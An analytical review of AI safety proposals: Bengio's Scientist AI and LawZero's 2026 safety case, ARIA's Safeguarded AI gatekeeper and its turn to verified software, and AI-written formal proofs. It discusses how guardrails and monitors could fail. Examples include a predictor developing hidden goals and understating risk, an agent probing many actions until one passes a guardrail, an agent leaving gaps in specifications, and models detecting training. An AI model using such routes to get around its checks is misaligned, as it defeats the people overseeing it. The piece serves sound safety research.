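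The rule for independent data, whose assumptions do not hold here, was extremely conservative. The rule for dependent data was similar when α was close to zero. It rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent died often. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as averaging, sometimes with more deaths and less reward, and sometimes the reverse. At large values of α, it usually underestimated the danger of actions with a true risk of 50%. The experiment does not show that this cautious rule beats averaging, so the argument for using it depends on the theorem.

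Even the cheating guardrail let the agent die often when its threshold was 0.1, because 25 actions that each have a 10% chance of death have a combined chance of about 93%. Keeping the risk for the whole episode at 10% would require a limit of about 0.4% per action. A bound on each action is thus much weaker than the same bound on everything the agent does, because risk accumulates over many steps, as small errors in a world model do.

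The paper lists several unsolved problems, including how to estimate the posterior efficiently and how to stop the guardrail from refusing too much. It suggests that a mentor could demonstrate harmless actions. Another problem is how to keep the agent from learning to exploit errors in the risk estimate.

### A guard without goals

In practice, the guardrail that the theorems treat as a calculation would be a powerful AI, and it could have goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, February 2025) says that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it constrains, or that AI may get around it. A guardrail that capable would itself be dangerous if it had goals, so the paper adds the requirement that it have none. The proposed system is called Scientist AI because it would explain data and estimate probabilities without pursuing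 any outcome.

Bengio and his coauthors argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and "affordances", meaning ways to act. They define a goal as a preference between outcomes that are otherwise equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing, but a classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities has no such preference. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it could act only by returning probabilities.

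A pure predictor can still influence the world, because people act on its answers. If the prediction that a candidate will win makes people vote for that candidate, several different predictions may each come true once published, and the system could in effect choose among them. A system trained for accuracy over the long run might even learn to make the world more predictable. Bengio and colleagues propose several precautions:

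- Training uses a fixed dataset and gives no reward for what answers cause in the world.
- Users can ask for the probability of an event on the assumption that nobody acts on the answer.
- The system keeps no memory from one question to the next.
- The system rejects contradictory questions, since any answer to them would satisfy the training objective.

They also expect the prior to count against theories that contain hidden agendas, since ten extra bits of description reduce a theory's prior by a factor of 1,024. This is a reasonable argument about the exact posterior, but the network only approximates that posterior, so the argument does not settle what a real training run will produce. The paper deliberately contains no equations, and it does not estimate the chance that a trained system has goals after all. LawZero's theorem of July 2026 addresses that question.

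Someone could also give the system goals from outside by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do and carrying out the answers. The paper proposes using a second copy of Scientist AI to screen for this, and adds that laws and security measures are also needed.

The proposed guardrail estimates the probability that an action violates at least one plausible interpretation of a safety rule, and blocks the action if that probability is too high. The paper is less definite about how to combine theories than the 2024 theorems are. In one place it recommends averaging the predicted harm over all plausible explanations, and in another it would block an action if any reasonable reading of the rule makes it plausibly harmful. In the example above, averaging lets the action pass, while the 2024 rule blocks it.

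The paper draws on two ideas from Dalrymple and colleagues: that AI with an explicit world model could provide safety guarantees, and that a simpler AI with guaranteed limits could take over when the guardrail rejects an action. The paper's own guarantee holds only as computing power grows without limit. Bengio and his coauthors say more research is needed to establish whether the guardrail would be fully reliable in a finite system, especially against an agent that hides its goals.

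### The founding of LawZero

Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal on 3 June 2025 to build Scientist AI. In its launch announcement, LawZero (2025) said that it aimed to develop research and technical solutions for "safe-by-design AI systems" and that its nonprofit structure would insulate it from market and government pressures. The announcement contains no numerical safety target. Mila, the Montreal AI institute that Bengio founded, had incubated the project and became its operating partner.

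The first donors included the Future of Life Institute, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Booth (2025), in *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Has a Plan to Make AI More Trustworthy*, put the total at nearly $30 million, compared with the roughly $200 billion large technology companies had spent on AI the year before. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Bengio expected the money to support a staff of 15 for about 18 months. A later grant from the Gates Foundation brought the total above $35 million, and LawZero has since announced a joint commitment of up to $300 million from Canada and Germany. Government money on that scale may make it harder to insulate LawZero from governments, although Bengio told Booth at the launch that he wanted to involve governments in its governance.

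### People, money and method

Bengio is the clearest tie between LawZero and ARIA. On 7 August 2024, ARIA announced in *Yoshua Bengio joins Safeguarded AI as Scientific Director* (2024) that he would advise its programme. Its stated reason was that his cautious Scientist AI "aligns closely" with the programme's plan for a gatekeeper, and it cited the GS AI paper as describing both. He was to concentrate on two parts of the programme, and ARIA has since redirected both.

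Bengio probably no longer holds his post at ARIA. The team section of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page did not list him in November 2026, and his own website listed positions at LawZero and Mila but none at ARIA. Neither mentioned a departure.

There are financial ties too. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which contains LawZero's July 2026 theorem, acknowledges support from ARIA and the Future of Life Institute, without giving amounts or saying what the support paid for. Tegmark, a coauthor of the GS AI paper, co-founded the institute, which was one of LawZero's first donors, and signed its *2024 Annual Report* (2026) as president. There is a smaller link to Russell, who wrote a 2024 article in *Science* on regulating advanced AI agents with Bengio and Michael Cohen, a coauthor of both the August 2024 theorems and the 2026 paper.

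None of this shows that the two efforts use the same method. They were closest in February 2024, when Bengio wrote that the ideal check would be a mathematical proof that no plausible hypothesis predicts serious harm, and named Dalrymple as the collaborator who would explore this approach. Bengio and Dalrymple both wanted to put a trusted system between a powerful AI and the world. But Dalrymple's gatekeeper was to rely on proofs, while the Scientist AI of 2025 relies on a neural network's probability estimates, which become exact only with unlimited computation. The 2026 paper does not cite *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*.

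## ARIA's Safeguarded AI and the turn to verified software, 2024 to 2026

ARIA backed Dalrymple's idea of a gatekeeper that relies on proofs with £59 million. In the Safeguarded AI programme's first thesis, from early 2024, ARIA set out to show that AI with a mathematical limit on its risk could beat existing methods in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid. Starting in November 2025, ARIA dropped much of this plan, and the programme now focuses on tools for formal proof and on using them to secure software.

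### The original plan

ARIA designed each part of the programme to address a common objection. The tools were meant to address the claim that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world. They would include a language for experts to write world models and specifications, and a program to check proofs about them. ARIA funded 22 theory projects to define the language, which were intended to produce a single dissertation-length document. Innovate UK Business Connect's funding notice, *ARIA*, put the budget for the software and its user interface at £14.2 million.

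ARIA planned to use machine learning to counter the claim that a provably safe AI could not compete with an ordinary one. It intended to give £18 million to one non-profit organisation to adapt frontier AI models for this purpose. The models would search for proofs, train controllers simple enough to verify with a proof, and help experts write world models. ARIA wanted this work kept secret because a method for making AI reliably meet any specification would also work for a malicious specification.

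The last objection was that nobody would use such systems. Nine teams were starting on applications in April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). The start-up HASH, for example, interviewed more than 80 people who work in biopharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their work. ARIA looked for fields that scientists already understand and that are hard mainly because they have many interacting parts. A good world model is more likely in such a field, but success there would be little evidence of how the approach would do in less predictable ones.

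### One action through the gatekeeper

The gatekeeper could check a whole controller before release, or check each action while the controller ran. In the second case, if an AI running part of a grid proposed to discharge a large battery, the gatekeeper would check that action.

Engineers have already written a model of the grid with AI assistance, and human experts have audited it. ARIA wanted the AI that helps with this to be at roughly human level, although the controller could be far more capable. The specification then limits the chance of harm. ARIA's example, put into words, is

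P(someone comes to harm who would have been unharmed had the AI done nothing) < 10⁻⁴.

The comparison with doing nothing excuses the AI from blame for accidents that would have happened anyway. This works poorly for a power grid. If the grid's controller does nothing, the power may fail and harm many people, so any harm the AI did to those same people would not count. A comparison with the existing human operators would avoid this problem. A single victim is also enough to violate the condition, so a blackout that harms thousands counts as no worse than an accident that harms one person.

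Another AI now searches for a proof about the proposed action, and a small program checks it. The proof must show that after the battery discharges, the backup controller is still very likely to return the grid to a safe state, which is the condition in Ammann's black-box simplex architecture. If the check succeeds, the gatekeeper releases the action. If it fails or runs out of time, the backup controller takes over, relying on the proof from the previous step. Speed is important because a slow verifier would keep handing the grid to the backup, and the capable controller would be of little use.

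### The political aim

ARIA's most ambitious aim for Safeguarded AI was a worldwide scientific consensus that developers could limit their use of frontier AI to systems with quantitative guarantees, and that this would be worth waiting for. ARIA supported this aim with a simplified game-theoretic model in which, under some assumptions, each party would have reason to keep to such an agreement as long as the others did. By ARIA's estimate, the wait had to be under 15 years, and safeguarded AI had to provide more than 5% of the potential value of unconstrained AI in the meantime.

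The proof tools were to be open to everyone, partly so that rivals could check each other's certificates. A later version of the thesis added a section on international cooperation, in which ARIA suggested joint workshops and coordinated funding. A country can use a certificate to show that a particular system complies, but not that it has no other system running in secret.

### The change of course

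In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the £18 million machine-learning award, shortly before applications were due to close, and moved the money into tools. Dalrymple explained the decision in ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Over the previous year, he said, "every frontier model has more capability than I expected at that point in time". A dedicated team now seemed much less valuable because "we now expect many of these capabilities to come online soon by default", so he had come to think that ARIA would probably choose none of the applicants.

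Dalrymple also had in mind a formally verified firewall as a new demonstration. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use the internet for connections that once ran over dedicated wires, and AI is making sophisticated attacks available to more people. He expected results sooner in information technology, where feedback is faster. He also hoped that AI companies would train their models on ARIA's tools. They could ask a model, "can you write code that carries a proof verified by a trusted kernel?" instead of asking whether it can write code that passes tests. The kernel is the small core of a proof checker.

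A model in training may learn to pass the tests without doing the task. Dalrymple argued that a proof is much harder to game because it must cover every case. He is right about the proof, but a model can still exploit a poor specification. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list provably satisfies it.

ARIA later also dropped the second phase of cyber-physical applications in favour of cybersecurity, and let the existing projects run to their planned end. It had wanted to demonstrate a way of deploying AI with much less risk than a general-purpose chat service, on the assumption that companies might not make high-risk, dual-use AI openly available. ARIA concluded that this assumption had turned out to be false. Dalrymple became Technical Advisor, and Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before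 it began, succeeded him as Programme Director.

In the new thesis of May 2026, ARIA added that timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely. I think this mattered more than the rapid progress in AI, which only made ARIA's machine-learning funding less necessary. The lower chance of agreement undermined the original purpose, because a safeguarded controller reduces the danger from AI only where people use it in place of an unsafe one. Secure software protects its users even if nobody else changes how they deploy AI, which is why ARIA now describes its goal as "societal resilience".

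### Fleets of agents and a small checker

The 2026 thesis starts from the problem that AI agents write software much faster than people can check it. ARIA cites a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job that would have taken human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. ARIA wants large numbers of these agents to write proofs along with the software. A shared database would accept a new theorem only if its proof passed the checker, so agents could build on each other's results without trusting each other.

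For physical systems, an ordinary proof may be too hard to find, so ARIA suggests having AI look for a certificate instead. One classic kind is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling until the system settles into a safe state. If a system's state *x* halves at every step, then *V*(*x*) = *x*² is a Lyapunov function because it falls to a quarter of its value each time. Nobody could write one by hand for a neural network that controls a power grid, but a second neural network might learn one. Checking a certificate is much easier than finding it, so the checker can be small.

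If the checker handles the proofs, people can spend their time on the specifications and assumptions. ARIA is funding work on interfaces that would show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. People who rely on a proof also need good reason to believe that it applies to the system they are using, which ARIA lists among the open challenges.

The thesis also says that ARIA's approach does not require blind trust in the agents, but that their usefulness still depends on how aligned and reliable they are. ARIA has not settled whether to assume that frontier models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030. The proof checker does not remove this worry, because AI would also help write the specifications and world models, and no proof checker can tell whether those are right. An agent with bad aims could leave a gap in a specification, and every proof that relied on that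 specification would still pass.

### The cybersecurity projects

ARIA's first applications under the new thesis are in cybersecurity, where formal verification has an encouraging precedent. In HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, formally verified components withstood sustained attack by a red team on real systems, including a manned helicopter. One of these components was seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, ARIA asks whether AI could now extend this kind of work to the scale of the Y2K repairs of the late 1990s.

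The call for proposals offered £20 million. According to ARIA's *Funding opportunities*, it was for three to six teams at about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each. ARIA has since funded eight projects with £22 million, an average of £2.75 million each. Their targets include the code on millions of Android devices and systems for containing AI agents. The call requires each team to build a security-critical component fit for real use, provide machine-checked proofs of its key security properties, and clearly state the threats and assumptions.

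Teams work in eight-week sprints, and a central red team attacks each verified system. The attacks are useful even when the proof is flawless, because they can expose a false assumption in it. For instance, a proof that an AI agent cannot escape its container might assume that the hardware works as documented, and the red team can look for ways it doesn't.

### How far AI-written proofs have come

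All this depends on AI making proofs much less work to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) puts the effort of verifying seL4 at 20 person-years. In 2023, Tegmark proposed that AI should write programs together with proofs. In 2025, he co-authored a benchmark for "vericoding", in which a language model receives a formal specification and must write a program that provably meets it.

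Anthropic's October 2026 project with the verification company Theorem dealt with software already in use. Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs software on unusual inputs to find crashes. The researchers turned the existing OSS-Fuzz tests, which try many inputs, into formal specifications. Claude then had to prove that no input up to a set size could make the test program crash with a memory error.

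A Russian-language report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), puts the input limit at 64 megabytes. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all. The proofs total about 180 million lines in the proof language Rocq. One compiled program of 18,000 machine instructions needed some 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 per instruction. People don't have to read the proofs if the checker is sound. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, notes that formal verification had until now been too expensive for almost everyone.

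Claude also found hundreds of bugs that earlier tests had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. It sometimes had to repair the code before it could prove anything.

The comparison with seL4 somewhat overstates what the new work achieved. The seL4 team proved that the kernel does what its specification requires, whereas most of Claude's proofs rule out only one class of failure, so a library could pass and still give wrong answers. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard, which is closer to what the seL4 team did. The proofs for the 123 libraries cover only single-threaded test programs, so they leave out any part of a library that its test program never uses. They also apply to code compiled for RISC-V chips, while most phones and servers run on other processors.

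Even so, the results support Dalrymple's bet that AI companies would develop proof-writing skills without ARIA's money. According to a podcast summary, TWiT.tv's *What Is Formal Code Verification and Why Does it Matter* (2026), Google DeepMind has been working on the same problem with AlphaProof Code, which writes proofs about compiled programs. But the cancelled £18 million was also for modelling systems such as power grids and for training controllers that a proof could cover. Proofs about software libraries are not evidence that companies will do that work by default.

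### What the proofs leave uncovered

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss a smaller case. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 write a formal version of one of the company's software kits, and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification firm, welcome the result but note that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. If the formal version differs from the real code, a proof about one may not hold for the other. They say that the bottleneck has moved to specification and modelling as proofs have become easier to produce. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is similarly optimistic about the technology but warns that formally verified systems can still have bugs.

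Anthropic's work on compiled code largely avoids the mismatch that Tolmach and Klaus describe, because the proofs are about the instructions the chip executes. In the terms of the 2024 paper, the world model is just a description of a processor, which is far easier to get right than a description of a virus or a power grid. The verifier is at or near the top of that paper's ranking. But the specification is narrow and rules out only software crashes.

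A proof's validity does not depend on who wrote it, so ARIA can plan to use agents that nobody fully trusts. But an AI with terrible aims could also write valid proofs, so the proofs are not evidence of its aims. Such an AI does not always need a bug to do harm. An agent with a valid password can delete a company's files, and a mail program without memory errors will still deliver fraudulent messages.

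The projects on containing AI agents come closest to restricting the AI itself. A proof might establish that an agent can communicate only through permitted channels, but somebody would still have to judge whether what the agent sends through them is safe. That judgment requires a model of the outside world, which the original gatekeeper also required.

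## LawZero's 2026 safety case measured against the 2024 definition

LawZero wants Scientist AI to judge whether what another AI does or says is safe. In July 2026, LawZero released a safety case for the Predictor, the trained core of Scientist AI. The Predictor returns the probability that a statement is true in a given context. The paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, addresses the danger that the Predictor might develop hidden goals in training and understate risks to serve them. LawZero's public announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes the argument as "a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee".

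### Separating claims from facts

An ordinary language model learns to continue text that people wrote, and it may pick up their aims along with their knowledge. Bengio and colleagues propose first converting every source into statements that are either true or false. The dataset would record direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems as facts, and almost everything else as a claim someone made, with its source and date. For example, it might record that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ claimed in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. That record is true whether or not the Earth is accelerating upward.

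A second component, the Explainer, proposes unobserved statements that could account for the records. Whenever a record shows that someone claimed X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among these statements, and the Predictor must assign it a probability. The Predictor is therefore trained to judge truth even in fields where nearly all the data are claims. The authors expect facts to be better explanations than the alternatives, because a single fact about a chemical compound can explain what many people wrote about it in different places. This is less obvious for beliefs that people copy from one another, and the authors list it among the assumptions to test.

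The training target is the Bayesian posterior, P*ₙ*(*y* | *x*), the probability of statement *y* in context *x* given a prior and a fixed dataset of *n* records. A loss function *J* measures how far the Predictor is from this target and is zero only when every answer matches. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that building in honesty "only requires changing the training objective and the way the data is processed". The paper leaves both changes incomplete, with requirements for converting the data but no finished algorithm, and conditions on *J* but no full formula.

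### Consequence invariance

Consequence invariance requires that training never reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers on the world. The Predictor may forecast those effects, and training may correct a forecast that differs from the posterior. But developers may not, for instance, choose between saved versions of the network by how accurate each proved after release. They may add what happened after release to a larger dataset for a later training run.

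Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, compares the Predictor to a weather model that has no preference about the weather. The Predictor's answers, unlike a weather forecast, can affect what they predict.

Formally, the requirement is a symmetry condition. Suppose σ relabels future events without changing the past or any prior probabilities. Training must then treat a Predictor *Q* and its relabelled version σ*Q* alike, with *J*(*Q*) = *J*(σ*Q*) and each training step equally likely for both.

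The paper's example is a number that starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step. If the published forecast for an upward move is between 1/4 and 3/4, it becomes the actual probability of that move, so accuracy alone would let a Predictor steer the number. But swapping up and down is a valid relabelling. A Predictor that respects this symmetry and pushes upward at −3 must push downward equally hard at +3, and it cannot push at all at zero. It therefore cannot drive the number to +5 from both sides, which would require an upward push at zero. It can still hold the number at zero, because that behaviour stays the same when up and down are swapped.

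Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They add that the protection depends on how many such symmetries their query language can express, which they do not analyse. They also apply the requirement to the training process, not the finished Predictor, because a network with ordinary errors will almost certainly break the symmetry.

### The guardrail

Before releasing an answer, the software around the Predictor uses it to estimate the probability of a harmful event *H* if the answer is released and if it is withheld. The software compares the log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), of these two probabilities and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by a threshold α or more.

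If α is ln 2, the rule allows any answer that less than doubles the odds of harm. Such an answer could raise a risk of one in a million to almost two in a million, or a risk of 10% to about 18%. The increase the rule allows therefore depends heavily on how dangerous the situation already is. The rule also assumes that withholding an answer is safe, and the authors say that settings where it isn't need a separate analysis.

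A second limit, *A*_safe, applies to the whole deployment, because a thousand answers that each raise the log-odds by 0.01 could together multiply the odds by about 22,000. LawZero further assumes that even a Predictor that matched the posterior exactly would stay within *A*_safe, rather than deriving this from the first limit.

A Predictor counts as *dangerous* if, even with its guardrail, it would raise the log-odds of *H* by more than *A*_safe compared with a system that never answers. Because these probabilities come from the posterior, a Predictor could cause a catastrophe that nothing in the data pointed to and still not count as dangerous.

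### Theorem 5.26

The central theorem bounds the probability that training yields a dangerous Predictor. At every training step,

P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ *C*_bad × *R*_shell.

The theorem groups Predictors into bands of similar loss. *R*_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band at initialisation, when the network's weights are still random. *C*_bad is an upper limit on how many times training can multiply a band's dangerous share. The proof is that, after any amount of training, the dangerous share of each band is at most *C*_bad × *R*_shell, so the average over all bands is too.

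The two constants determine whether the bound is reassuring. If *R*_shell is 10⁻⁹ and *C*_bad is 1,000, the probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. If *C*_bad is instead 10⁹, the bound is 1, so it gives no information. The theorem requires only that *C*_bad be finite, and Bengio and colleagues state that neither constant can be computed directly in practice.

A bound of one in a million would also limit only the probability that the Predictor is dangerous, not the probability of harm. Suppose *H* has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening if the system never answers, and *A*_safe is ln 2. A Predictor that is not dangerous may still raise that chance to 2 in 10,000. The total probability of harm under the posterior is then at most about 2.01 in 10,000, nearly all of it from the 2 in 10,000 that the designers' choice of *A*_safe allows.

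### Why the constants might be small

The authors argue that *R*_shell is small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. They imagine a Predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot that could gradually harm users who were healthy at the start. Harming 100 users over 100 critical messages each would take 10,000 wrong approvals. If 1% of the Predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all of them is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. The authors caution that the 1% is illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence.

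This warning matters more than the number because a single flaw could cause all 10,000 errors. For example, a network might never have learned to recognise slow manipulation. If one Predictor in a million in some band has such a flaw, *R*_shell is at least one in a million, however many users the harm involves.

An even simpler flaw is a Predictor that gives the same probability of harm in every situation. Its estimate is the same whether a message is approved or blocked, so a guardrail that uses only the *change* in risk would approve everything. The authors expect untrained networks to err on the safe side, since an estimate near 50% is above any low threshold for harm. That holds for a threshold on the risk itself, but the theorem's guardrail uses the change in risk. Untrained networks may well give the same estimate everywhere, and *R*_shell is the worst share in *any* band, including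 the least accurate ones. A second theorem in the appendix reduces this problem by bounding each band separately.

The appendix also offers a geometric argument that does not assume independence. It treats a Predictor's errors on a set of questions as a direction in a space with one dimension per question. If there are a million questions, 10,000 of them matter for the harm, and every direction is equally likely, then those 10,000 account for 1% of the total squared error on average. The chance that they account for at least 2% is below 10⁻⁸⁴⁹. The authors acknowledge that the argument can fail if the harmful errors lie in directions that are much more common than others. Flaws that affect many answers at once are a likely source of such directions.

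The case for a small *C*_bad relies on consequence invariance. Nothing in training pushes towards dangerous Predictors, so training could favour them only if danger happened to correlate with something that does affect training, such as the shape of the loss function. This is a good reason to expect less deception than from a system trained to win approval, but it does not give *C*_bad a value, and a factor of a billion could still arise by accident if *R*_shell is small enough.

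Bengio and colleagues suggest searching narrow loss bands for dangerous Predictors. The search could refute a claim that *R*_shell is small by finding many of them, but it could not prove the claim by finding none. The 2024 paper identified the same weakness in red-teaming. Sampling is also difficult because random weights almost never produce an accurate Predictor, so drawing more of them would reveal very little about the accurate bands, where training is supposed to end.

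### Component by component

Bengio and colleagues do not compare their safety case with the 2024 definition. Their reference list omits the GS AI paper and the August 2024 theorems, both as released on 2 July and in the version dated 14 July. The two frameworks can still be compared.

| Component | A strong case under the 2024 framework | LawZero's 2026 case |
|---|---|---|
| World model | An explicit model that experts have audited, or a proof that it is a sound abstraction of physics | A neural network's approximation of a posterior over statements in ordinary language |
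| Safety specification | A formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable | A harmful event named in words, with a limit on how much the system may raise its odds |
| Verifier | A proof certificate or a sound bound on the probability of a violation | A threshold on the Predictor's own estimate of risk, with a theorem about how training could go wrong |

LawZero's world model probably belongs at level 2 on the 2024 scale if people can check the Explainer's statements against known science, and at level 1 if they cannot. The larger difference is in coverage. The 2024 definition requires the world model to include every future effect that matters to safety. Bengio and his coauthors say that whether their posterior identifies the relevant hazards is a "credible question not settled by our theorems".

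The specification is at level 2, meaning it is written in natural language and interpreted by an AI. This lets LawZero address harms that nobody can yet write in formal logic, and the posterior can give weight to several readings of the words. The authors concede that defining harm well enough to withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, but argue that *H* need not be perfect because it affects only the guardrail and the analysis. However, a capable agent checked by the guardrail may look for harmful actions that the definition of *H* misses.

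LawZero's 2026 safety case differs most from the 2024 definition in its verifier. People can trust a small proof checker for reasons unrelated to the AI, but LawZero's guardrail relies on estimates from the network whose honesty is in question, so it needs a theorem about that network's training.

The 2024 framework applies regardless of how developers made an AI, but LawZero's case depends on the Predictor's training history. Someone who receives only the finished network cannot confirm that its training was consequence-invariant, and LawZero says this property is hard to certify from behaviour. A regulator would therefore need trustworthy records of the training run. The case would no longer cover the Predictor if it were trained further by reinforcement learning on real-world results.

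### How strong the guarantee is

The strongest guarantee that the 2024 definition accepts is a proof that the system is safe on every input, and LawZero does not offer one. The definition also accepts an upper bound. Theorem 5.26 has that form, but it would provide a quantitative guarantee only if someone could establish upper limits for both constants.

The safety case comes closest to the weakest guarantee the 2024 definition accepts, an estimate that converges as computation grows. In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues give a simpler result for readers who doubt that *C*_bad is small. As computation grows, the Predictor approaches the posterior, and the guarded system's risk approaches that of a guardrail using the posterior. This result involves neither constant, but it assumes that training converges and that the posterior's guardrail is adequate. It also gives no rate of convergence,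 so nobody can tell how close a particular Predictor is to the posterior. LawZero has therefore made a conditional argument for this form of guarantee, but has not yet shown that any actual system meets the 2024 definition.

### Objections the authors answer

One objection is that a network might contain knowledge that never reaches its answers, a problem known as eliciting latent knowledge. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer must state its reasoning in ordinary language, the Predictor assigns a probability to each statement, and training penalises inconsistencies between them. They admit that knowledge the network cannot put into words may stay hidden. According to a summary of Bengio's earlier talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, such a system may withhold knowledge but will not lie. In a guardrail, however, failing to report a known danger can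 do as much damage as a lie. Bengio and colleagues finally argue that hidden knowledge becomes dangerous only through a coordinated pattern of errors, which the theorem already covers. On that argument, the strength of the objection depends on the size of *R*_shell and *C*_bad.

Goals might also arise by accident, for instance if training produced a network that internally pursues its own aims. LawZero argues that the source of the errors makes no difference to the bound. This is correct, and it is a strength of the approach because nobody has to detect goals inside the network. However, a goal is also an obvious example of a single flaw that coordinates thousands of errors, so a calculation that assumes independent errors is a particularly poor guide to how rare such a network would be.

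LawZero acknowledges the worry that data and computation are finite, but argues that approximation errors do not create a reward for steering the world, and that the guardrail can use wide safety margins and withhold answers when it is uncertain. The first argument addresses only hidden goals, and an honest Predictor with too little data can still approve something lethal. How wide the margins should be depends on the size of the error, which LawZero leaves to future work.

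### What the case excludes

The paper explicitly excludes several kinds of harm:

- misuse by people who deliberately apply an honest Predictor to harmful ends
- honest, uncoordinated mistakes due to a lack of data or computation
- the behaviour of agents built on top of the Predictor
- adversarial questions and prompt injection, in which text contains instructions meant to hijack an AI
- deployments in which several Predictors interact

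These exclusions are reasonable for a first theorem, but they are a problem for the first product LawZero plans. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* reports that Scientist AI will start as a guardrail on systems such as Claude and Gemini. A capable agent could try many versions of an action until one passed the guardrail. The Predictor's errors would not have to be coordinated for this to work, because the agent would find and combine them. LawZero expects that recording untrusted text as a claim, never as an instruction, will give some protection, but it has not proved this.

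### Outside criticism

Most of the available criticism concerns earlier versions of the design. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a system asked how to cure cancer might answer with steps that include building an agent to do it. LawZero's guardrail is supposed to catch such an answer, but its safety case does not cover what people then build.

The same post argues that nobody can learn what causes what from observation alone, so a system that never acts will understand the world less well than its rivals. A commenter replied that causes generally precede effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. The July paper contains a better reply, which is that the dataset can include the results of experiments other people ran, and separate software can run new ones, as long as training does not reward the Predictor for their outcomes.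 The system could therefore learn about causes without acting, but this does not show that it would keep up with AI trained directly by trial and error.

In a discussion of the 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues, another LessWrong commenter questioned the distinction between predicting and acting. A program that rates chess moves is a classifier, but it becomes a player when someone plays its top-rated move. Consequence invariance separates a program trained on a fixed set of games from one rewarded for winning, but it does not stop people from turning the first program into a player. To prevent that, LawZero relies on explicit, audited criteria in the surrounding software.

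### Experiments and funding

Bengio and colleagues report no experiments with a trained Predictor. They propose testing whether it distinguishes "X is true" from "someone claimed X" across paraphrases, translations and unfamiliar subjects. The safety case requires a Predictor trained from scratch, but they suggest that fine-tuning an existing language model could give early evidence.

LawZero's *Research* page describes an experiment on existing language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed each model's internal activity while it processed a particular sentence, and the models could often identify that sentence with perfect accuracy. The models could also learn from examples to tell random noise from dropout, a common training technique that switches off parts of a network. A model might therefore be able to notice when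 it is being trained, but the experiment is not evidence about *R*_shell or *C*_bad.

LawZero will soon have far more money for such work. On 16 September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a commitment of up to CAN$300 million from Canada and Germany. Riehl (2026) reported in *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that the money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing in Canada through the data-centre companies Hypertec and 5C. According to Be Giant, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.
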